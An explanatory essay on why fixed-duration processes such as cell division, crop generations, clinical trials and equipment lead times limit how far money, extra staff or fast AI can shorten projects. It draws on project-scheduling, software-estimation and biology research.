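# Physical Processes That Take Fixed Time, and How They Limit What Money and Compute Can Buy

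## Wall-clock time, dependent steps and the critical path

Many tasks in science and industry involve waiting that extra workers, machines or money can shorten only so far. Concrete has to cure before it bears a load, and cells have to divide before a laboratory can experiment on them. Project managers and computer scientists both have terms for how such waits limit the speed of a whole project, and the two sets of terms can be used together.

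*Genome engineering using the CRISPR-Cas9 system* (Ran, Hsu and colleagues, 2013) gives a time for each step of changing a gene in human cells with CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Near the end, someone picks out a single edited cell, which takes two to three hours, and lets it multiply until it has enough descendants to work with, which takes two to three weeks. Adding more laboratories would not make the cells multiply faster.

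The reason is that all the cells must descend from the same edited cell, and each division has to finish before the next can begin. Human cells divide about once a day, as McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, so one cell becomes roughly 16,000 (2^14) in two weeks and about two million in three. If the cells didn't need a common ancestor, a laboratory could use money to shorten the wait by starting with more of them.

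Cell divisions are therefore **dependent steps**, meaning each can start only when the one before it has finished. The two to three weeks are **wall-clock time**, the time that passes from the start of a task to its end, however many people or machines work on it. Wall-clock time is different from effort, which is tiny in this case.

A thousand laboratories could grow a thousand cell lines in the time one laboratory takes to grow one. That would multiply **throughput**, the number of items or experiments finished per unit of time, without changing **latency**, the time one item or experiment takes from start to result. *Large-scale single-cell cloning of genome-edited cultured human cells by On-chip SPiS* (2023) reports more than 2,600 lines established with a cell-dispensing machine, a number few laboratories could manage by hand. Latency has hardly changed. *Protocol for permanent gene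 repression by CRISPR-adenine base editing* (Daliri and Clement, 2025) still allows about two weeks for each edited mouse cell to grow into a usable colony.

The same imbalance exists in computing. Patterson (2004), in *Latency Lags Bandwith*, compared successive generations of processors, memory, networks and disks over 20 to 25 years. In processors and networks, bandwidth (data throughput) had grown 1,000 to 2,000 times, while latency had improved 20 to 40 times. Distance accounts for part of the gap, because a signal takes at least a microsecond to reach a computer 300 metres away, and adding a second cable lets more traffic through without making any of it arrive sooner. Latency still improved a lot because engineers built better parts. Buying more of the old parts would have increased only bandwidth.

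### A project in six tasks

Here is the whole gene-editing project, slightly simplified. The durations come from Ran and colleagues, with their longer figure for task C and their shorter one for task D.

| Task | Days | Waits for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the guide molecule that steers the cut | 1 | nothing | day 1 |
| B. Build the DNA that carries the guide | 3 | A | day 4 |
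| C. Culture cells and put the DNA into them | 4 | B | day 8 |
| D. Grow a line from one edited cell | 14 | C | day 22 |
| E. Measure how often the edit worked in the mixed cells | 3 | C | day 11 |
| F. Sequence the new line to confirm the edit | 3 | D | day 25 |

The chain A, B, C, D, F takes 25 days. It is the project's **critical path**, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, which sets the shortest possible duration. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US government's audit office, asks managers to identify this path because it determines the earliest completion date and shows which delays matter. Task E is off the path, so it could finish two weeks late without delaying anything, and a laboratory that paid to halve its duration would still get the cell line on the same day. Shortening task B by a day would finish the project a day sooner.

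### Work, span and the shortest possible duration

In parallel computing, the *work* W of a job is the total time of all its tasks, and its *span* S is the length of its longest dependent chain. Here W is 28 days and S is 25. Now let p teams share the job. In one day they can do at most p days' worth of work, so the duration is at least W/p. They also have to go through the longest chain in order, so the duration is at least S. Both limits hold at once:

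duration ≥ max(W/p, S)

With two teams, W/p falls to 14 days, but S stays at 25, as it would with a thousand teams. The largest possible **speedup** (the old duration divided by the new one) is therefore 28/25, or 1.12. Even that overstates the benefit of extra teams, because growing cells need little attention and one person could do task E in the meantime.

If the laboratory instead wants to edit fifty genes, each in its own cell line, the work rises to 1,400 days but the span stays at 25, since no line has to wait for another. Ten teams now need at least 140 days, and at most 165 if no team stands idle while a task is ready. The upper limit comes from Brent's law, a standard result in parallel computing, which caps the duration of such a schedule at W/p + S. More teams keep helping until W/p falls to the span, at 1,400/25 = 56 teams. In practice, sixty teams can finish in exactly 25 days,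 and adding more would not shorten that. Fifty of them follow one gene each, and the other ten do five of the E measurements each while the cells grow.

Real projects often take longer than this lower bound because dividing work among people adds the work of coordinating them. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, argued that workers and months are interchangeable only when people can split a task without having to talk to each other. If every worker must coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 1,770 for sixty. Fifty independent gene edits need little of this coordination, but a large program needs a lot, and Brooks held that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Like the bound, his summary ties the number of months to a project's sequential constraints, and the useful number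 of workers to how many independent subtasks it has.

### Rounds of experiments

The gene-editing project has a complete plan from day one. Research often lacks one, because nobody can choose the next experiment sensibly until the last has given its result. Researchers then work in **rounds**. A round is a batch of experiments that run at the same time and whose results the researchers see before they design the next batch. The number of rounds a project needs one after another is its **serial depth**. If every round has the same latency, the lower bound becomes very simple:

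duration ≥ serial depth × latency

Serial depth is the number of rounds of experiments that must happen one after another, however many experiments each round contains. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, does not consider this a hard physical limit, because a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel and so lower the serial depth.

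In a recent project that illustrates the formula, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI used the language model GPT-5 to design experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, looking for a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. The project took six rounds over six months, according to ManufacturingTomorrow, and included 36,000 experiments, according to R&D World. That averages 6,000 experiments and one month per round. With twice as many robots, the laboratory could have run 12,000 experiments per round, but six one-month rounds would still have taken six months.

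A round took a month, but reactions of this kind usually run for hours, so most of the month presumably went on preparation, measurement, analysis and waiting for equipment. The formula holds for whatever latency a project has, but it cannot be used to work out how far that latency could fall.

### True minimum durations and waits that resemble them

The **minimum duration** of a step is the shortest time in which anyone could complete it with the technology available at the time, however much they spent. Spending more can often bring a step closer to this minimum, though each further day saved tends to cost more. Going below the minimum requires a change in technology.

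Tuberculosis testing shows how much a minimum time can depend on "the technology of the day". The bacterium doubles only every 15 to 20 hours, so growing enough of it to detect takes 10 to 15 days in liquid and two to five weeks on solid media, according to *Evaluation of five liquid culture media for rapid detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (2025). GeneXpert, a newer test, detects the bacterium's DNA directly, so the bacteria don't need to grow first. In *Evaluation of the GeneXpert MTB/RIF in patients with presumptive tuberculous meningitis* (2018), it usually gave a result within two hours, while culture took 20 to 56 days. Culture remains the reference method, so GeneXpert replaces it only for some purposes. A different method could also shorten task B in the gene-editing project. Ran and colleagues describe a way of preparing the guide that takes two hours instead of three days,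 though it is best suited to quick tests of many candidate guides. Three days is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum time for task B, because it is the minimum for only one method.

Several other kinds of wait look like minimum durations to the person waiting. You can tell them apart by asking what would shorten each one.

In a queue, the item is ready to be worked on, or the machine is ready to run, but someone else comes first. A higher bid can move a buyer up. Many queues are caused by a shortage, where the world has too few of some machine or material, and money buys more of it once producers have expanded. An institutional delay comes from a law or an organisation's habits, such as a committee that meets once a month, and people could decide to change it.

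Delays caused by missing data are the easiest to misjudge, because the data may already exist elsewhere. If a company spends a year on an experiment whose result is already in a competitor's files, the experiment itself may need the full year, but copying the file would take seconds. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists the need for data as a limit on AI separate from the speed of the outside world. His example is particle physicists, who have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Nobody has collected the measurements they need, so getting them takes as long as building and running a bigger accelerator.

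Real delays usually combine physical limits with rules that people can change. Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, requires the developer of an offshore wind farm to study the site for two consecutive twelve-month seasonal cycles, without interruption, before submitting an environmental impact assessment. Money can't make the second winter come sooner, but the agency itself chose to require two cycles, and it can revise the standard. The 2013 version was already the third update (Beiersdorf 2014).

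The physical minimum applies to observing the site, not to getting a permit. Learning by direct observation which birds and porpoises use a site in each season takes a year, and learning anything about how one year differs from the next takes two. More survey aircraft would give better counts, but not sooner. The authorities could accept one year of data, or let building start during the survey, but they would then be deciding with less knowledge. If somebody has already surveyed the same waters for a neighbouring project, part of the wait is for data that already exist.

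When a machine has a two-year order book, most of the wait can be time in the queue. Say the maker ships one machine a month, takes four months to build each, and has 24 orders. **Lead time** is the time from ordering a thing to having it in working order, including any time in a queue. For the last buyer in line it is 24 months, of which only four are building time. With a high enough bid, this buyer could get the machine in about four months, but every buyer it overtook would wait a month longer. One rich customer can therefore pay to skip the queue, but the customers as a group can't shorten it by outbidding each other, because there are too few machines. If the maker spends a year doubling its output, it will have shipped 12 machines by the end of that year and can ship the other 12 in the next six months. The last delivery then comes after 18 months instead of 24. Money spent on expansion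 speeds up deliveries only after the first year, and the expansion has dependent steps of its own.

This matters for forecasts of computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* extrapolates by assuming that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power adds a year of lead time. How much that year can be shortened depends on what causes the delay. A single laboratory could outbid its rivals to spend less time in a queue, but the industry as a whole would have to wait for new factories.

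### Why the question arises for AI

Developers can copy a trained AI model and run the copies on faster chips. A laboratory can split a cell culture in two, but each half still grows only as fast as its cells divide. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pictures millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Yet he expects that a project such as developing a cancer cure may have an irreducible minimum time, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments have to follow one another. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware, but they too allow that such systems would need some time for physical tests. Computation can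 also have dependent steps. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue that some problems, including physical simulation, need long sequences of calculation that can't be split efficiently among more processors. Faster chips can run those sequences in less time, but they don't make cells divide faster. In the gene-editing project, only task A consists mainly of thinking. An AI that did it instantly would cut the project from 25 days to 24, an example of Amdahl's law. If it also recognized that the two-hour method of preparing the guide was good enough, the project would take about 21 days, including two weeks of cell division.

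## How much faster money can make a project

Extra laboratories could not shorten the two weeks of cell division in the gene-editing project, but most projects also contain tasks that go faster with overtime, more staff or a more expensive supplier. The **time-cost trade-off** is the relation between a project's duration and its cost. Textbooks usually draw it as a curve, with duration on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. As the duration shrinks, the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply, and the curve ends at the project's minimum duration.

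### Crashing a project

Project managers call it "crashing" when they pay to shorten a project. They find the critical path, pay to speed up whichever of its tasks is cheapest to shorten, and then work out the critical path again, because a different chain of tasks may now be the longest. As an invented example, suppose a company is fitting out a new laboratory.

| Task | Waits for | Normal duration | Shortest duration | Cost of each week saved |
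|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the laboratory | nothing | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | $10,000 |
| B. Build the rooms | A | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | $20,000 |
| C. Order equipment and receive it | A | 8 weeks | 7 weeks | $15,000 |
| D. Install and test the equipment | B and C | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | $40,000 |

At the normal pace the critical path is A, B, D, which takes 21 weeks. The chain A, C, D takes 19, so paying for faster delivery would not shorten the project at first. Design is the cheapest task to speed up, so the company first pays to shorten it by two weeks, the most possible. Then it pays the builders to save two more weeks, which brings the project down to 17. Both chains are now equally long, so to save another week the company has to shorten either B and C together, for $35,000, or D alone, for $40,000. It shortens B and C first, and then D.

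| Project duration | What the company has just paid for | Cost per week saved | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 weeks | nothing | none | $0 |
| 19 weeks | A, two weeks | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 17 weeks | B, two weeks | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 16 weeks | B and C, one week each | $35,000 | $95,000 |
| 15 weeks | D, one week | $40,000 | $135,000 |

At 15 weeks, A, C and D are all as short as they can be. The builders could still save a week on B for another $20,000, but the rooms would then stand empty until the equipment arrived. A company that hurried every task from the start, without looking at the critical path, would have spent $155,000 to finish on the same day.

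How much a company should shorten the project depends on what a week is worth to it. If it spends $25,000 a week on rent and salaries while it waits, it gains from buying the first four weeks but would lose money on the fifth, so it stops at 17 weeks. If each week of delay costs it $100,000, it shortens the project to 15 weeks, and it would stop there even if each week cost $10 million.

### Why haste costs more

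The table assumes a price for each week. In real projects, part of that price pays for duplicated work. Suppose an engineer has two candidate methods, each of which takes six months and $1 million to try and has an even chance of working. Trying the second only if the first fails takes nine months and costs $1.5 million on average. Trying both at once takes six months and costs $2 million. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI agents, which can pursue several lines of work in parallel and drop the worse ones. This uses more computation in total but produces an answer sooner.

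People in a hurry also make decisions before the results are in. The company could order its equipment before the design is finished. That would save weeks if the design held, but the company would pay twice if it changed. Deciding early can also delay a project. Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, interviewed 20 senior energy executives and concluded that subsidies with a deadline may tempt developers to rush the studies that normally come before an investment decision. They expect such rushing to cause more delays and failed projects.

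People and organisations can also absorb what they are given only so fast. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) named the general effect "time compression diseconomies" and used it to help explain why a rich company often can't quickly copy a rival's strengths. In one of its examples, an American asks a British lord how he got such a fine lawn. The visitor is happy to pay for the soil, the seed and the daily watering, but then learns that he must "just keep it up for five centuries". Another example is a business student, who may not learn as much in a one-year course as in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

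Dierickx and Cool treat this as the law of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. Know-how is a stock, like water in a bath, and research spending is the flow from the tap. A company can change the flow overnight but has to wait for the stock to build up. They claim that spending on research at a given rate for a given period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half the period. Suppose a company spends r dollars a year for T years and gains T × f(r) in know-how. The claim then holds whenever doubling r less than doubles f(r). If f(r) were the square root of r, doubling the rate and halving the time would yield only 71% as much know-how. To gain the full amount in half the time, the company would have to spend at four times the rate, and so twice as much in total.

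Dierickx and Cool say that not every asset behaves this way, and they point to two ways to avoid the wait when one does. A company can buy the asset from an owner willing to sell it, although this doesn't work for things like customers' trust. It can also find a substitute. Xerox had an extensive service network for its copiers. Instead of building a matching network, Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, so the time needed to build such a network mattered much less.

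### Adding people to a late software project

Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers take time to train and larger teams take more time to coordinate. Suppose a manager adds five programmers to a team of ten. For the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half the time of five colleagues who teach them, so the team does 7.5 person-months of work instead of ten. After that, all fifteen work at full speed. If the original team had four months of work left, the larger team finishes in about 3.2 months. If it had one month left, the larger team finishes about five days later than the original team would have. In this example, adding people delays the project if the original team had less than a month and a half of work left. Including the extra time spent on coordination would raise that threshold.

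So the law is plausible when a project adds staff near its end, but much less so when it adds them near the start. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM (2019), goes further and says the law describes bad management. He argues that a competent manager can use extra staff to deliver sooner, within limits.

The statistical evidence mostly concerns a weaker claim than Brooks's law, that output per developer falls as teams grow. Gote and colleagues, in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), found this decline when they compared eight measures of productivity across a large sample of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four different tools and got the same negative relation with all of them. But total output can rise even as output per person falls. If a team doubles and each member becomes 40% less productive,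 the team still does 20% more work. Researchers have also disagreed about whether large open-source teams produce more or less per person, a debate covered in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). Gote and colleagues think some of the contrary findings arose because the analysts neglected how unevenly team sizes are distributed.

*Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression*, by QSM, a company that sells software-estimation tools, more directly compares small and large teams writing business systems of about 100,000 lines of code. A typical 4-person team used 24.5 person-months of work and a 32-person team used 178. The large team finished about one week sooner, at seven times the cost, and made over five times as many defects, which then took time to fix. Managers may well give large teams the harder projects, so the comparison probably overstates the harm from extra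 people. Even so, the 28 extra people probably did little to shorten the schedule.

AI agents need less teaching than new employees, but they do have to coordinate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of agents on three programming tasks and found that larger teams generally helped more when the work split into independent parts than when steps depended on each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested teams of up to nine agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes limiting which agents communicate with each other through a "surgical team" structure, named after Brooks's remedy for human programmers.

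### Software schedules that no budget is supposed to reach

Barry Boehm and Lawrence Putnam, two pioneers of software estimation, built models in which rushing a project raises its cost and some schedules are too short to meet at any budget.

Boehm's model, COCOMO, estimates a "nominal" schedule for a project under no time pressure, then raises the estimated cost if the project must finish sooner. In the 1981 version, finishing 25% sooner raised the cost by 23%. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* that the 2000 version, fitted to 161 industry projects, increased this to 43%. Their own analysis gave medians of 62% and 94% in two overlapping datasets, though each median rests on only about a dozen projects with very tight schedules. The model has no entry for a cut of more than 25%. Meyer treats 25% as a real limit, close to a universal constant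 of software engineering, based on software writer Steve McConnell's survey of studies and cost models.

Putnam's formula is much harsher. It relates the size of a program S to the total effort K and the development time t:

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

C is a constant for the organisation's productivity. For a program of fixed size, effort is then proportional to 1/t⁴. Finishing 10% sooner takes 1.5 times the effort, finishing 25% sooner takes 3.2 times, and finishing in half the time takes 16 times. Putnam also held that each project has a minimum development time, and he called anything shorter the "Impossible Region". QSM, the company he founded, says that no organisation in its database has successfully completed a project there.

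The formula has a weak basis. In *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024), on the blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones traces it to a line fitted through nine projects. Putnam plotted productivity, S/K, against what he called difficulty, K/t². Effort, K, is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second, so a project that happens to use a lot of effort will tend to look both unproductive and difficult, whatever the true relation. In *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law*, Suelmann (2014) applied Putnam's method to unrelated random numbers and still got a trade-off between effort and time. Jones also looked at 47 commercial projects that Ross Jeffery studied in 1987. In Jeffery's own fit, effort for a program of a given size hardly depends on duration.

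QSM's claim about its database is also weaker than it sounds. QSM says it learned where the minimum lies from that data, and a boundary drawn around the fastest projects on record will naturally have no projects beyond it. The models disagree about where the boundary is. Yang and colleagues note that SEER-SEM, a rival model, treats any schedule shorter than its optimum as impossible, while COCOMO only estimates a higher cost. In their data, managers described 99 of the 161 projects as having had a normal schedule, yet 19 of those 99 took less than 77% of the time COCOMO estimated. Either many of these projects approached or passed the supposed limit without their managers noticing any pressure, or the estimates were badly off. If the estimates are that unreliable, "75% of nominal" isn't a usable limit for any particular project.

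The nominal schedule only describes what teams usually do. Boehm put it at 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months, so a project of 1,000 person-months would take 25 months, and Meyer's limit would be just under 19. According to *The Impossible Region, Revisited*, QSM's projects from this century average 2.0 times the cube root, or 20 months for the same effort. An ordinary recent project is therefore near the limit calculated from Boehm's figure, although the two sets of data may not count the same phases of work. Software projects surely have minimum durations, since programmers have to design, write and test in some order, but these models don't establish what they are.

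### Evidence from factories, oil fields and clinics

The classic estimate outside software is Edwin Mansfield's. Lee (2023), in *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm's Speed and Cost*, cites Mansfield (1971) for the finding that costs rise by 1.75% on average for each 1% cut in development time. At that rate, finishing a $10 million project 10% sooner would raise its cost to about $11.75 million. Lee also cites a later estimate by Mansfield of 4.3% for electrical goods and instruments, which implies that Intel would have paid $8.6 million more to finish its 386 processor two weeks earlier.

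Lee's own data cover natural gas liquefaction plants between 1996 and 2007, and there too, shorter building times went with higher costs. Companies that entered the market later built faster and paid more. Lee's explanation is that they were more certain of demand, so opening earlier was worth more to them, and that they had learned from the plants already built. This learning moves the whole curve, since a company that knows more can build in less time for the same money.

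Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, found nearly the opposite in a broader sample from the oil and gas industry. They estimated how cost varied with time in 459 investment projects around the world from 1997 to 2010. About 88% could have been both faster and cheaper, while speeding up the other 12% would have cost more. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. This waste was smaller in projects with more experienced managers, at larger firms and in politically stable countries.

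The two results are compatible if most projects are well above the time-cost curve, which gives the lowest cost for each duration. A badly run project can become both faster and cheaper until it reaches the curve, after which more speed costs more money. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida conclude that time compression diseconomies exist but are less common than researchers have assumed. Their $6.3 million estimate doesn't mean that a manager could gain that much just by setting an earlier deadline, because a deadline doesn't fix problems such as broken equipment or a contractor dispute, which make a project both late and expensive.

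The best evidence here on how quickly organizations can absorb experience comes from fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, compared how much clinics' success rates improved as they treated more patients. Clinics that gained experience faster improved less from the same amount of it. This shortfall was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller at those that employed someone to coordinate the different specialists. Srikanth, Anand and Stan suggest that the specialists learn at different rates, so some fall behind when a clinic grows fast.

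Growth doesn't always carry this penalty. *Getting Down to Business* compared American fertility clinics that chains had bought with other clinics, and found that the acquired clinics carried out 27.2% more treatment cycles after the purchase and their success rates rose by 13.6%. A chain can bring in methods that its other clinics have already worked out, so money can buy experience quickly when someone else already has it.

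### What past durations say about minimum durations

If most projects have slack, the time a project took is poor evidence of the time it needed. Large energy projects seldom keep to their schedules. Greig and colleagues found that clean-energy and industrial decarbonisation projects took 1.51 times as long as planned on average, across 401 projects with data on delays, and 1.39 times for those completed since 2000. In oil and gas, JPT, a petroleum-engineering journal, reports that 78% of very large projects did badly, with schedules that slipped by 30%. Some of these delays reflect optimistic plans rather than slow work. But durations also change a great deal over the decades. Global Energy Monitor (2026) puts the median time to bring an oil or gas field into production at 8.5 years for fields that started up in 2025, against 3.5 years in 1960–1980. Newer fields may be harder to develop,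 but the earlier median is evidence against treating 8.5 years as the minimum for this kind of project. Some recent data centres and factories have also been built much faster than usual.

This weakens the common argument that if a kind of project has always taken ten years, it will keep taking about ten years whatever anyone spends. Better management might remove several of those years and save money as well, and an AI that was good at planning and coordination could do the same without any new technology. We also shouldn't assume that a badly run project would be as expensive to speed up as Mansfield's figures suggest.

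Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's result concerns modest changes to projects as companies actually ran them. It doesn't change the minimum duration at the end of the curve, and it gives no reason to think that a three-year project could take three weeks. Suppose the laboratory in the example had really taken 30 weeks, nine of them lost to slow decisions. Deciding promptly would cut the duration to 21 weeks and save $225,000 in rent and salaries. Spending $135,000 of that on crashing would cut it to 15 weeks. The company would have halved the duration and still saved money, so the 30 weeks on record were a very bad estimate of the minimum. But the project couldn't take less than 15 weeks as long as the equipment took seven weeks to arrive, and the company can't tell from the laboratory's own records whether a supplier really needs those seven weeks.

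## Laboratory experiments, biological growth and clinical trials

Biologists can often find out how long a step must take by studying what takes the time in the organism. The table gives typical durations for some common steps. Most of the figures for bacteria and cells come from *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* (Nahas). The figures for crops come from *Faster, Smarter, Precise* (Mladenov, Šućur and colleagues, 2026) and *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* (Habib, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). The trial phases follow the US Food and Drug Administration's general guide.

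| Step | Typical duration | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium *E. coli* divides | 20 minutes at best | Making proteins, above all ribosomes |
| A human cell divides in culture | About a day | About 8 hours to copy the DNA, and most of the rest for the phases before and after |
| Cloning a gene in *E. coli* | At least 3 days | Bacteria grow into colonies overnight, then for another day in liquid |
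| Growing a line from one edited human cell | 2 to 3 weeks | 14 to 21 divisions in a row |
| Mouse gestation | About 3 weeks | Development of the embryo |
| Mouse lifespan | 2 to 3 years | Ageing |
| One generation of wheat in the field | Usually a year | Seasons, ripening and seed dormancy |
| One generation of soybean in the field (a Japanese variety) | 102 to 132 days | Day length, temperature and ripening |
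| Phase 1 drug trial (safety and dose) | Several months | Watching each group of volunteers before raising the dose |
| Phase 2 trial (first signs of benefit) | Several months to 2 years | Finding patients and waiting for an effect |
| Phase 3 trial (proof of benefit) | 1 to 4 years | The same, with more patients and longer follow-up |

### Why a bacterium can't divide in a minute

To divide, a cell has to make a second copy of everything in it. *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (Belliveau, Chure and colleagues, 2021) examines the main jobs this involves in *E. coli*, from taking in sugar to building the cell wall. The cell can do nearly all of them faster by making more of the proteins responsible. Copying the DNA takes about 40 minutes, twice the shortest division time, but it doesn't limit how fast the cell divides. As *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains,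 the cell starts new rounds of copying before earlier ones have finished, so each daughter cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied.

Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins by joining amino acids, are the exception. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, which only another ribosome can join. At 17 amino acids per second, the fastest rate that Belliveau and colleagues use for *E. coli*, one ribosome needs about 440 seconds, or a little over seven minutes, to make the proteins for another. Extra ribosomes don't shorten this time, because the cell has to copy them too. Ten thousand ribosomes have to make ten thousand more, which takes as long as one ribosome making one.

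A real cell takes longer because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins. If L is the number of amino acids in a ribosome, r is the number a ribosome joins per second, and φ is the share of the cell's protein that consists of working ribosomes, then

doubling time = ln 2 × L / (r × φ)

For *E. coli* to double in 20 minutes, φ has to be about 25%. A cell made only of ribosomes (φ = 1) would double in about five minutes, but it could not feed itself. This is shorter than the seven-minute limit given by Belliveau and colleagues because ribosomes share the work and the first new ones can join in before the last are finished. The finished parts also have to assemble, and *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) assumes this takes about two minutes. At the fastest growth rates, the supply of ribosomal RNA is a second bottleneck,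 because the cell has a limited number of copies of the genes for it and each copy yields enough for about one ribosome per second.

The exact limit depends on how fast ribosomes work. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* assumes 21 amino acids per second, which brings the time for one ribosome to copy another down to six minutes. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles in 9.4 minutes. If its ribosomes worked at the speed of *E. coli*'s, they would have to make up more than half its protein, so they may well be faster. *E. coli*'s 20-minute doubling time is therefore not the minimum for all bacteria, but this calculation gives no reason to think a bacterium could divide in one minute.

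Engineers have had little success making cells divide faster. Nahas describes a South Korean team that gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra places to start copying its DNA, which cut its doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. A Californian team stripped a small bacterium down to its essential genes to make a simpler cell, but the latest version takes twice as long to divide as its predecessors. A smaller ribosome would in theory help more. Nahas estimates that omitting 27 ribosomal proteins not common to all life would save about four minutes per ribosome, but *E. coli* may need some of them.

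### Faster organisms and faster generations

Switching to a faster-growing organism is easier than speeding up a slow one. *V. natriegens* forms visible colonies in as little as six hours, while *E. coli* needs at least 14. For cloning, the switch loses little, because the researcher only needs the bacterium to copy DNA. Avoiding cells altogether could save more time. McCarty estimates that cloning without organisms, or with *E. coli* that grew twice as fast, would shorten an experiment by a day or two.

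The substitution is riskier when the researcher wants to learn about the organism itself. HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells, divide every 17 hours indefinitely, whereas cells taken fresh from healthy tissue slow down or stop after a few divisions. HeLa cells are convenient because their growth control is broken, but this also makes them a poor guide to how healthy tissue would respond to a drug that affects growth. Similarly, mice age about thirty times faster than people, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

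Crop breeders can keep the same species and shorten its generations. After crossing two parent plants, they let the offspring pollinate themselves over several generations until the line breeds true, with matching copies of nearly every gene. Each generation halves the share of genes whose two copies still differ, so six generations leave 1/2^6, or 1.6%. Planting more fields doesn't reduce the number of generations needed, because each one grows from the seed of the last.

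"Speed breeding" shortens each step. Breeders of wheat and similar crops grow the plants indoors under about 22 hours of light a day, harvest the seed before it is ripe, and dry it in an oven so it sprouts at once. Mladenov and colleagues report four to seven generations a year for such crops, compared with one in the field or two to three with winter nurseries. Soybean needs a different schedule because long days delay its flowering. In the fastest protocol that Habib and colleagues review, the plants get 12 hours of light a day until they flower at about 24 days, then 22 hours a day, and a generation takes 63 days.

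Speed breeding produces a new crop variety only somewhat sooner. Going from a first cross to a registered variety usually takes ten to fifteen years, including four or five years of trials in several places. In *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs*, speed breeding gets through the first four generations in one year instead of four, but the later generations still take a year each. The whole cycle therefore falls from eight years to five, which makes it only 1.6 times faster.

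Breeders can't skip the field trials, because a growth chamber shows only some of a plant's qualities. Disease resistance in the chamber tends to match resistance in the field. Mladenov and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.92 between chamber and field for the severity of Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease of wheat. But they also cite a study that found no correlation for the number of spikelets on a wheat ear. Yield and drought tolerance have to be tested in real fields and weather. Seed harvested unripe to save time sprouts less reliably and grows into less productive plants. Habib and colleagues add that harvesting every plant on the same early date may unintentionally select for those that mature early.

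### What robots and AI have removed from laboratory time

Laboratory experiments also involve a lot of time when nothing is growing or reacting. Samples wait for someone to load them, instruments stand idle, and results wait for someone to decide what to do next. Automated laboratories reduced this idle time in 2025 and 2026.

An AI agent at the University of Toronto mostly saved idle time and did not speed up the measurements or the chemical reactions themselves. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let it choose which chemical samples to measure, send them to the instrument and interpret the results, within limits that a researcher had approved. It once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher and submitted 13 samples. It could also reduce the number of measurements needed. When the team replayed the stored data, the agent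 reached the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order.

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) timed each part of a robot's laboratory work separately. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm and saved the programs it wrote for later use. Between its first and third attempts at pouring a set weight of water, the model's thinking and programming time fell from 18 minutes to 6, while the arm's movement time fell only from 3 minutes 5 seconds to 2 minutes 34 seconds. The same system then made a conductive gel in 3 hours 39 minutes, not counting waits for the human operator. Stirring and heating took 2 hours 1 minute of that, so even if everything else had been instant, the work would have been only 1.8 times faster. The recipe set those two hours, however, and a different recipe might need less.

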